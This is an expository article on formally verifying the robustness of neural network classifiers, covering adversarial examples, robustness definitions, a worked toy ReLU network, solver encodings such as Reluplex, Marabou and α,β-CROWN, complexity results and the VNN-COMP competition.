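# Proving neural network robustness for every input: machine-checked proofs and solvers compared

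## Robustness as a claim about every input

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a class, such as "pedestrian" or "road sign". Training fits that function to examples. A network can do very well on those examples and on new test images, yet still misclassify an image that a person could not distinguish from one it classifies correctly. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that no such failure exists within a stated range of inputs. The property they have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the class.

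Researchers call an input that breaks robustness an adversarial example. Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, show one built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network correctly classifies the original image as a 0, but after faint changes to the pixels it classifies the image as a 3 with 92% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, misclassify an image without changing any pixel value by more than 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

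Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. An image has thousands of inputs, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is small. Random noise rarely has this effect because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out.

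That makes random testing a poor guide. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers and sampled random points near each image. They found that 100% of the samples met one robustness condition, a limit on how far the outputs may move. For a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures of clothing, Marabou, a program that checks all the points at once, could prove the same condition around only 0.5% of the images. The two figures can both be right, because sampling estimates how often a random change causes a failure, and that estimate can be close to zero even in a region that contains a failure.

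Attack algorithms search harder. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. But a failed attack proves nothing either, and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) contains a neat case: an MNIST "eight" that survived 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, at a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel. An exact solver then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a "two". For this reason Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat the accuracy a network keeps under attack as an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might lower it. (A successful attack, on the other hand, is conclusive. One network in their study classifies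 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%.)

Testing every allowed input is infeasible. The small colour images in that study consist of 3,072 numbers, and the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each number lets it take up to 17 of its 256 possible values. This gives roughly 10^3780 possible images around a single photograph. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many.

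### What exactly must hold

Most of this work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass numbers through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function σ. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b therefore maps an input v to σ(W·v + b). ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer usually omits it, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, and exact reasoning about it relies on this property.

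Defining a "small change" requires a distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If inputs have two coordinates, the points within ℓ∞ distance ε of a centre fill a square, and the points within ℓ2 distance ε fill the disc inside it. An ℓ∞ limit allows every pixel to change by the full ε at once, but an ℓ2 limit of the same size does not.

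Write ‖x − x₀‖ for the chosen distance. A network N is locally robust at the input x₀, with radius ε, when

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀)).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out two drawbacks of local robustness. The guarantee covers only one neighbourhood, and somebody has to choose ε for each point, because an input near the border between two classes should have a smaller radius than one deep inside a class. A further limitation is that the formula does not require the class at x₀ to be correct. A network that labels a cat "truck", and labels every nearby image "truck" as well, is locally robust there. Some definitions, including the one Casadio and colleagues use, put the true label into the formula instead.

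Another condition ignores classes and limits the movement of the outputs:

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

Bounded output change and same-class robustness are different conditions, and in general neither implies the other. Outputs can move a long way without changing which of them is largest, and a tiny movement can reverse two nearly equal ones. In one clothing classifier that Casadio and colleagues trained, the bound on output change held around 100% of the images, and the same-class condition held around 34% of them. The second figure may be lower partly because they used true labels, so images that the network already misclassified would count as failures. Lipschitz robustness is stricter, requiring that the outputs move by at most L times the distance that the input moved, for some constant L. This implies bounded output change with δ = L·ε. It is also hard to achieve,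 and none of their eight networks satisfied it around any image.

All these definitions start from a chosen x₀, but global robustness does not. A useful definition of global robustness cannot require any two inputs within ε of each other to share a class. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) write in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere." Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) observe in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that only a trivial classifier could meet this requirement, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

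Workable global definitions are weaker. Most limit how much the outputs can differ between any two nearby inputs in a region. Katz and colleagues (2017) use this kind of definition, as does *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Athavale and colleagues instead require nearby inputs to get the same class, but only where the network is confident. With a confidence threshold of 80%, for example, their definition allows a small change to turn a photo labelled "dog" at 95% into one labelled "cat" at 60%, but not at 90%. They reason that a careful user would discard a 60% answer anyway. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition in the literature, so a claim of global robustness is hard to interpret without its formula.

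Every version of the global claim has two unknown inputs, while a local claim has one. To check global claims, Katz and colleagues had to give their solver two copies of the network, one for each input. They found these claims significantly harder to prove than local ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

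f1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)

f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 2·f2 − f1

Let the network assign class A when y is below 1.5, and class B otherwise. Desmartin and colleagues ask instead whether y can lie between 4 and 5, but a threshold of 1.5 leaves a smaller margin. At the centre (0.5, 0.5), f1 is 1.5 and f2 is 0, so y = −1.5, well inside class A. The claim to prove is local robustness at that centre with ℓ∞ radius 0.5, meaning that the network assigns class A to every input in the square [0,1]×[0,1].

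At the corners of the square, y = 0 at (0, 0), −2 at (1, 0), −3 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 1). All four values are below 1.5, but that alone doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5 at the points in between. Random sampling can mislead even in two dimensions. With a threshold of 0.9, the claim is false because y = 1 at (0, 1), but the inputs that violate it fill only 1/800 of the square, so 100 random samples would miss them all about 88% of the time.

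### Searching for a counterexample, or deriving the claim

A solver reaches certainty by turning the claim round. "Every input in the square has y below 1.5" is false exactly when some input in the square has y of at least 1.5, so the solver searches for such an input. The query consists of these constraints:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

f1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 2·f2 − f1 and y ≥ 1.5

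The verdict is either SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable). SAT comes with values that meet every constraint, and those values are a counterexample. UNSAT means no such values exist, so the original claim holds. For the toy network, the correct verdict is UNSAT. When a network has many classes, the last constraint becomes a list of alternatives, one for each class that the network must not assign to the input.

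In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain that VNN-LIB, the standard input format for network verifiers, supports only the search form. Users must therefore negate their claims by hand, and one line of mathematics can become a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. This is easy to get wrong. For example, the negation of "below 1.5" is "at least 1.5", but a user might write "above 1.5" instead. If the radius in the toy example is widened to 0.6, y reaches exactly 1.5 at the corner (−0.1, 1.1), so the robustness claim is false. A search for y above 1.5 would still correctly return UNSAT, and the user would wrongly conclude that the claim holds.

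A proof works forwards. Take any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. Then 2·x1 + x2 is not negative, so f1 = 2·x1 + x2. Now there are two cases. If x2 ≤ x1, then f2 = 0 and y = −2·x1 − x2, which is at most 0. If x2 > x1, then f2 = x2 − x1, and

y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1,

which is at most 1, because x2 is at most 1 and x1 is at least 0. Either way y is below 1.5. The argument used nothing about x1 and x2 except that they lie in the square, and a rule of logic allows the step from an arbitrary input of that kind to all of them.

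A global bound would also work. The toy network is steepest where both neurons are active and y = x2 − 4·x1. Shifting each input by at most ε there changes y by at most 5ε. The slope is gentler everywhere else, so the limit of 5ε holds from any starting point in the plane. From the centre, y can rise to at most −1.5 + 5·0.5 = 1. The global bound therefore gives a local guarantee at every input where y is far enough from the threshold. Tobler and colleagues built their certifier on this principle.

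### The tools and what they require

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced one specialised for ReLU networks, and Marabou grew out of that work. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are network verifiers, meaning solvers built for neural networks, whether or not they use SMT methods.

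A method is sound if every claim it proves is true, and complete if it settles every claim given enough time. The toy network shows how a method can be sound without being complete. Over the square, f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but useless here, because 2 is above the threshold. It overshoots because no single input makes both f2 equal to 1 and f1 equal to 0. A method that stopped there could report only "unknown" or, as Fukuda and colleagues describe, raise a false alarm. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing claims about networks, describes Marabou as sound and complete, and another verifier, ERAN, as incomplete. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is also complete, but its developers limited it to 1,200 seconds per image, which left some images undecided.

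A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person. The main examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Lean. The proof about the toy network could be entered almost unchanged, with each inequality justified. Proof assistants can express far more than a solver's query language, including theorems about all networks of some kind, but a person has to supply much of the reasoning.

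Some programming languages can express such claims as types. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as "a real number between 0 and 1". Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness fits this form. The toy network would be typed as a function that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number below 1.5, and a program that passes the type checker satisfies the claim. A dependent type can include values, as in "a vector of length n", so the type checker can reject a layer whose weight matrix has the wrong size. A dependent type can also express a whole theorem, and writing a function of that type amounts to proving the theorem. For the toy claim, the function would take any input, together with evidence that it lies in the square, and return evidence that y is below 1.5.

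Each of these guarantees depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. SAT verdicts need little trust, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample. UNSAT verdicts have no such quick test, as Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, and network verifiers are complicated programs that typically calculate in floating-point numbers instead of exact real ones. The trusted base for UNSAT therefore includes the whole solver, the translation of the network and the hand-written query. For a proof in a proof assistant, the trusted base is smaller, consisting of the definitions that the proof is about and the program that checks its steps. The definitions must still match the real network, because if even one weight is mistyped, the proof applies to a different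 network.

The two routes overlap a good deal. Type checkers for refinement types usually pass the attached conditions to an SMT solver. F*, a language that Komendantskaya and colleagues tried, delegates some of its proving to Z3. Vehicle sends claims about a network to Marabou and exports the result to Agda, where it can be used in proofs about a larger system. Some solvers can also accompany an UNSAT verdict with a certificate, which is data that a separate, simpler program called a proof checker can use to confirm the verdict. Desmartin and colleagues wrote their proof checker in the theorem prover Imandra so that they could also prove things about the checker.

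## How solvers decide the claim

A ReLU neuron has two phases: it is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when the sum is negative. (At zero, both phases give the same output.) If a solver fixes the phase of every neuron, the network becomes linear, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities, and fast algorithms can either find a solution or show that none exists. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2^n combinations of phases. An algorithm that tries them all always finishes with the right answer, so the problem is decidable.

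This means four linear programs for the toy network and about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 ReLU neurons, the size that *Reluplex* was built for. Practical solvers differ mainly in how they avoid most of these cases.

### Why the problem is decidable but hard

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves something more general. Linear real arithmetic is a logic whose formulas compare sums of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output f fits into it as

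(z ≤ 0 and f = 0) or (z > 0 and f = z).

Joining one such formula per neuron translates a whole network in polynomial time. An algorithm can then decide any statement about the network in this logic, including statements with nested quantifiers. Bollig's proof writes real numbers in binary, as infinite strings of digits, and builds automata that read several strings side by side. For example, one automaton accepts three strings when the third number is the sum of the other two. "Or" corresponds to merging two automata, "not" to taking the complement of one, and "there exists x" to erasing the string for x. The statement is true exactly when the final automaton accepts something. Bollig does not aim for an efficient algorithm, and practical solvers work quite differently.

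A robustness query needs only the quantifier "there exists", because it asks whether any input in the region gets the wrong class. With only that quantifier, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

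*Reluplex* claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, confirming the result. To show that the problem is in NP, the original proof guesses a counterexample and runs the network on it. But real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and the proof doesn't show that there is a counterexample short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of each ReLU neuron, which takes one bit per neuron, and solve the resulting linear program. The problem is therefore easy when a network has few ReLU neurons, however many inputs it has.

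For the hardness half, they translate 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list such as

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. A final neuron adds up the three clauses. Its output is 3 exactly when every clause holds, as it does for the inputs 0, 1, 1, 0. Asking a verifier whether the output can be 3 therefore solves the 3SAT problem, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3SAT solver.

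This assumes that every input is 0 or 1, while a real network also accepts 0.4. The *Reluplex* construction includes a small subnetwork meant to reject anything that isn't close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that it lets through every number in between. Their replacement computes

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the query requires it to be 0 for every input. They go on to show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. Keeping networks shallow or simple is no way out.

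The discussion above concerns the search for a counterexample. An UNSAT verdict, which proves robustness, is harder to justify because no known form of evidence for it is always short.

Verification takes polynomial time when the number of inputs, d, is fixed, but the exponent grows with d. A network with ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer is linear on each of at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)·d) pieces of its input space, and a solver can check these pieces one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of hardness called W-hardness, which is evidence that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent. Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, so finding an exact global bound isn't an easy alternative.

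### What changes with sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are activation functions built from the exponential function; sigmoid is e^z/(e^z + 1). Their graphs are curved, so no finite list of linear cases describes them exactly. Isac, Zohar and colleagues prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that verification with these functions is decidable if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote. *Verisig* (2018) contains a proof that one special case, sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, is decidable under mild assumptions about the weights.

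A small error tolerance removes the obstacle. For example, the solver checks whether an output can reach −ε instead of 0. Isac and colleagues report that the problem is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for verification with a margin, covering the smooth functions sigmoid, tanh and GELU. It contrasts this with exact verification, which for some functions, such as arctan, is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

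The tolerance can cause a false alarm when a claim holds by less than ε. In the toy example, y never exceeds 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so any tolerance below 0.5 would not change the verdict.

### Weights as equations, ReLUs as triangles

An encoding that tools still use comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The weights become exact linear equations. For the toy network, with z1 and z2 for the weighted sums that enter the two ReLUs, they are

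z1 = 2·x1 + x2

z2 = x2 − x1

y = 2·f2 − f1

The ReLUs need more care. Suppose a solver has established that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU over that range is a line with a bend at zero, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, and f ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers replaces the ReLU with these three inequalities and passes them to a linear-programming solver. This relaxation allows every pair of z and f that the neuron can produce, plus some that it can't. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the original problem has none either, so the robustness claim holds. If the relaxed problem does have a solution, that solution may not satisfy the original problem.

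The limits l and u come from interval arithmetic at first. Over the square [0,1]×[0,1], z1 lies between 0 and 3, so f1's neuron is always active and f1 = z1 exactly. The other sum, z2, lies between −1 and 1, and its triangle has the upper edge

f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2.

Narrower limits on the variables give smaller triangles, so Ehlers adds the query's constraints, such as y ≥ 1.5, and uses the linear-programming solver to find the largest and smallest value of each variable. The new limits tighten the relaxation, and the process can repeat.

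### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex*, from the same year, builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. Some trial values may lie outside their permitted ranges, and the algorithm corrects them one at a time while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its sum z and its output f, and also lets their trial values temporarily violate f = ReLU(z).

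On the toy query, a run might start with all values at 0. Since y must be at least 1.5, the algorithm raises it to 1.5, and the equation y = 2·f2 − f1 then requires f2 = 0.75. Every value is now within its range, but z2 is still 0, so f2 doesn't equal ReLU(z2). The algorithm repairs this by raising z2 to 0.75, which requires x2 = 0.75. But x2 also feeds f1, which rises to 0.75, so f2 must rise to 1.125 to keep y at 1.5. Then z2 must also rise to 1.125, which would require x2 = 1.125, outside the square.

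Repairs can go on like this because no counterexample exists. In the *Reluplex* experiments, the solver stopped repairing a neuron after five attempts and split the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. When a counterexample does exist, repairs alone may find it. The worked example in *Reluplex* uses a small network that always returns its input. The algorithm searches for an input that gives an output between 0.5 and 1, and finds 0.5 without splitting.

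A further technique can make splits unnecessary even when the answer is UNSAT. During the search the solver uses each equation to tighten the limits on its variables. In the toy query this is enough:

- y ≥ 1.5 and f1 ≥ 0, so 2·f2 = y + f1 ≥ 1.5, and f2 ≥ 0.75.
- A positive output means that the neuron is active, so z2 = f2 ≥ 0.75.
- x2 = z2 + x1 ≥ 0.75, so f1 = 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0.75.
- Now 2·f2 = y + f1 ≥ 2.25, so f2 ≥ 1.125. But f2 is at most 1.

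The contradiction gives UNSAT without any splitting. Real networks usually need some splitting, but after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened limits had often fixed the phases of all the others. The limits also help with backtracking. If the solver reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and traces it to the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

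Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made these calculations at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error from time to time and, if the error is too large, recomputes its equations from the original ones. *Reluplex* states that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, which still combines a simplex engine with case splits and tightened limits, but by default uses a procedure called DeepSoI in place of neuron-by-neuron repairs. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero with a partly random search. If that fails, Marabou splits on the neuron that it estimates has the largest effect on the total. Splitting also takes less computation than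 before, because it changes the limits on an existing variable without adding an equation.

For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou has a separate mode that replaces the curves with linear constraints. When these allow a spurious counterexample, it adds more constraints and solves again.

### A switch for each neuron

Another exact encoding treats the phase as a variable that can only be 0 or 1. This makes the query a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which general-purpose commercial solvers such as Gurobi exist. In the version that Sälzer and Lange give, each neuron gets a switch s and an auxiliary variable r, and its ReLU becomes

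z = f − r, f ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, f ≤ M·(1 − s), r ≤ M′·s,

where M and M′ are constants large enough never to exclude a value that the neuron can take. If s = 0, then r = 0 and f = z, so the neuron is active. If s = 1, then f = 0 and it is inactive.

The input region has to be bounded so that finite values can be chosen for the constants M and M′. For the toy neuron with −1 ≤ z2 ≤ 1, both can be 1. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then include f2 ≤ 1 − s and f2 − z2 ≤ s, and adding them gives 2·f2 ≤ z2 + 1, which is the upper edge of Ehlers's triangle. With M = u and M′ = −l, the same relaxation gives the triangle's upper edge for any neuron, so tight limits l and u matter as much here as they do in the other methods.

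Some tools still use this idea as one component among several. Marabou has an optional mode that tightens the limits and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi. The α,β-CROWN team describes a similar combination for smaller networks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### Propagating bounds

Solving a linear program for every neuron is slow on a large network. Bound propagation instead uses simple arithmetic to compute bounds on the neurons' values, one layer at a time. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. On the toy network it gives y ≤ 2, the bound that was too weak to prove the claim. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores that f1 and f2 depend on the same inputs.

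Linear bound propagation remembers these dependencies. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the origin of the versions in use today. They bound each neuron from above and below by a linear expression instead of a number, and substitute the expressions backwards until only the network's inputs remain. For the toy network, f1 = 2·x1 + x2 exactly, and f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 with z2 = x2 − x1. Therefore

y = 2·f2 − f1 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1) − (2·x1 + x2) = 1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1.

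This proves the claim. The method improves on intervals because x2 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The method inserts the most unfavourable input, here x1 = 0, only in the last step. The result happens to be exact, since y = 1 at the corner (0, 1).

Ehlers's triangle has two lower edges, f ≥ 0 and f ≥ z, and a linear-programming solver can use both. Substitution has room for only one lower line per neuron. Any line f ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the radius in the toy example grows from 0.5 to 0.55, so that x1 and x2 range from −0.05 to 1.05. Now z1 can dip to −0.15, so f1 needs a lower line too. The upper line for f2 becomes (z2 + 1.1)/2. With α = 1 for f1, the bound is

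y ≤ 1.1 − 3·x1 ≤ 1.25,

and the claim still holds. With α = 0, the cancellation disappears and the bound rises to 2.2. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to choosing these slopes well. The tool treats them as adjustable numbers and improves the bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. As the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues explains, the whole calculation runs on graphics processors.

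CORA and PyRAT, which also took part in the 2025 competition, instead propagate zonotopes, symmetrical regions with flat sides that likewise capture how neurons depend on one another. Marabou runs a DeepPoly/CROWN pass each time its search reaches a new state and feeds the resulting limits back to its simplex engine.

### Branch and bound, and learning from dead ends

When the bounds fail to settle a claim, the solver can split it into cases and compute bounds for each. This is called branch and bound, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern verifiers work this way. The solver keeps a list of open cases, starting with only the original query. It takes a case from the list and propagates bounds. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, it discards the case. If it finds a real counterexample, it stops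 and reports SAT. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose phase is still undecided and adds two new cases to the list. When the list is empty, it reports UNSAT.

In the toy network, only f2's neuron has an open phase. Splitting on it gives the two cases of the hand-written proof, y = x2 − 4·x1 ≤ 1 if the neuron is active and y = −2·x1 − x2 ≤ 0 if it is inactive. A current solver would not split here, because linear bounds already prove the claim. It would need the split to prove a slightly different claim, that y never exceeds x2 in the square. The linear bound gives only y − x2 ≤ 1 − 3·x1 − x2, which equals 1 at the corner (0, 0) and so is too weak to prove this claim. After the split, y − x2 is −4·x1 in the active case and −2·x1 − 2·x2 in the inactive one. Neither can be positive in the square, which proves the claim.

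Each case also comes with a condition on the inputs, which can tighten the bounds. Consider the lower bound on y in the active case, where the expression to minimize is x2 − 4·x1. Without the condition, the minimum is −4, at (1, 0), but that corner has x2 < x1 and so belongs to the inactive case. β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, subtracts a multiple β of x2 − x1, which the condition requires to be at least 0. With β = 1, the lower bound becomes −3·x1, which is at least −3. The method therefore accounts for the split using only simple substitution. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude spurious solutions but no real ones.

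A solver can also split the input region, which lets even plain interval arithmetic prove the toy claim. Cutting the range of x2 at 0.5 and 0.75 gives upper bounds for y of 1, 1 and 1.25 on the three strips, all below 1.5. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since halving the range of every pixel in a 28×28 image would produce 2^784 pieces. When Marabou divides a query among several processors, it splits the input region by default only if the network has ten or fewer inputs.

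When a solver splits on phases, it reaches many dead ends, some for the same reason. If it finds no solution when neuron 3 is active, neuron 8 is inactive and neuron 12 is active, it can record a conflict clause that rules out this combination. If it later reaches a case where neurons 3 and 12 are both active, it can conclude that neuron 8 is active too, with no further arithmetic. SAT solvers, which work on true-or-false formulas, had long used this technique.

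Ehlers brought clause learning to network verification, using a SAT solver to choose the phases and a linear-programming solver to check each partial choice. Short clauses exclude more cases than long ones, so when a check fails, Ehlers looks for the neurons that caused the failure. The method loosens each phase constraint by an adjustable amount and finds the least loosening that would make the problem solvable. Neurons that need no loosening can often be left out of the clause.

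NeuralSAT is a current tool that follows the same plan but mainly uses bound propagation to test the choices. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers compare its design to Z3's. One component handles true-or-false choices and learns clauses from conflicts, and the other checks whether those choices are possible for the network.

Verifiers normally discard everything they have derived when a query ends. This wastes work in a search for the largest safe radius around an image, which takes a series of nearly identical queries. Elsaleh and colleagues proved that a conflict clause remains valid if the new query has a smaller or equal input region and the same or stricter output conditions. In the toy query, for instance, the inactive phase of f2's neuron is a conflict by itself because y can't reach 1.5 there. The solver can reuse that fact at radius 0.4 but has to check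 it again at radius 0.6. Adding clause reuse to Marabou made some tasks up to 1.9 times faster.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends branch and bound to verify that a classification survives arbitrary changes to a few pixels. A 28×28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets of five pixels. The tool splits on which pixels change instead of on phases. It bounds the network's output for each group of pixel choices by substituting linear expressions back to the input, as CROWN and DeepPoly do, and passes the cases it can't divide further to a mixed-integer solver.

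### One network and one region at a time

In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, a task consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The property might be local robustness within one radius of one image, so verifying a hundred images takes a hundred runs.

These solvers handle one network at a time because their equations must be linear. In z1 = 2·x1 + x2, the weight 2 is a known number. If the weight were also unknown, the equation would contain w·x1, a product of two unknowns, and would no longer be linear. These solvers therefore cannot express a theorem about all networks of a given kind.

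A solver's result covers only one region because each triangle, each constant M and each learned clause depends on the bounds l and u, which hold only for the region in the query. In a larger region, the bounds are looser and the triangles are larger. If the region is unbounded, a neuron can be unbounded too, and its triangle then has no upper line.

Solvers also require a query whose only quantifier is "there exists". Some properties don't fit that form, such as Bollig's example of a network that can produce every possible output, meaning that for every y there exists an x with N(x) = y. A counterexample would be a y that no x produces. Trying values of x and y can't confirm one, because the solver would have to rule out every x for each candidate y. Bollig's automata can decide such statements in principle, but each step from "there exists" to "for all" requires complementing an automaton,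 which can make it exponentially larger.

Global robustness avoids nested quantifiers but needs two copies of the network, one for each input. Bollig formulates fairness the same way, as a search for two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute and get different decisions. The problem stays in NP, but the number of neurons doubles, so the number of phase combinations is squared. For the toy network, the count rises from 4 to 16, and for a network with 300 ReLU neurons, from about 2 × 10^90 to about 4 × 10^180.

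Relaxation also works less well on two copies. If both copies of the toy network receive the same input from the square, their outputs are equal. But a solver that relaxes each copy separately bounds one output from above using f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 and the other from below using a line such as f2 ≥ z2/2. The resulting output bounds differ by 1 everywhere in the square, so they can't exclude a difference of 1 between the outputs, even though the inputs are identical. The differential zonotopes of Athavale and colleagues address this by bounding the difference between the copies directly.

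## How large a network solvers can verify

A network's parameter count (its number of weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle it. The number of inputs that may change, how far they may change, and how the developers trained the network matter at least as much. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver α,β-CROWN proved robustness claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In the same competition, it failed to settle more than a third of the claims about two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

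### The 2017 baseline

Reluplex's developers tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its 5 inputs include the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. Its 5 outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

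General-purpose solvers did poorly on these networks. Given eight simple queries and four hours for each, Z3 solved none and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. But all of those queries had solutions, and proving that a query has none took much longer. One safety property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. Another property took 50 hours on a single network.

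The developers also checked local robustness at five inputs of one network, and the slowest proof took four hours. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

ACAS Xu is still a competition benchmark, but it is no longer hard. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of its tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of the tools, PyRAT, proved the "clear of conflict" property in under three seconds for each of the 45 networks, not counting start-up time. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which accounts for some of the speedup.

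### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The competition uses the standard ONNX file format for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with 64 processor cores and one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used a graphics processor.

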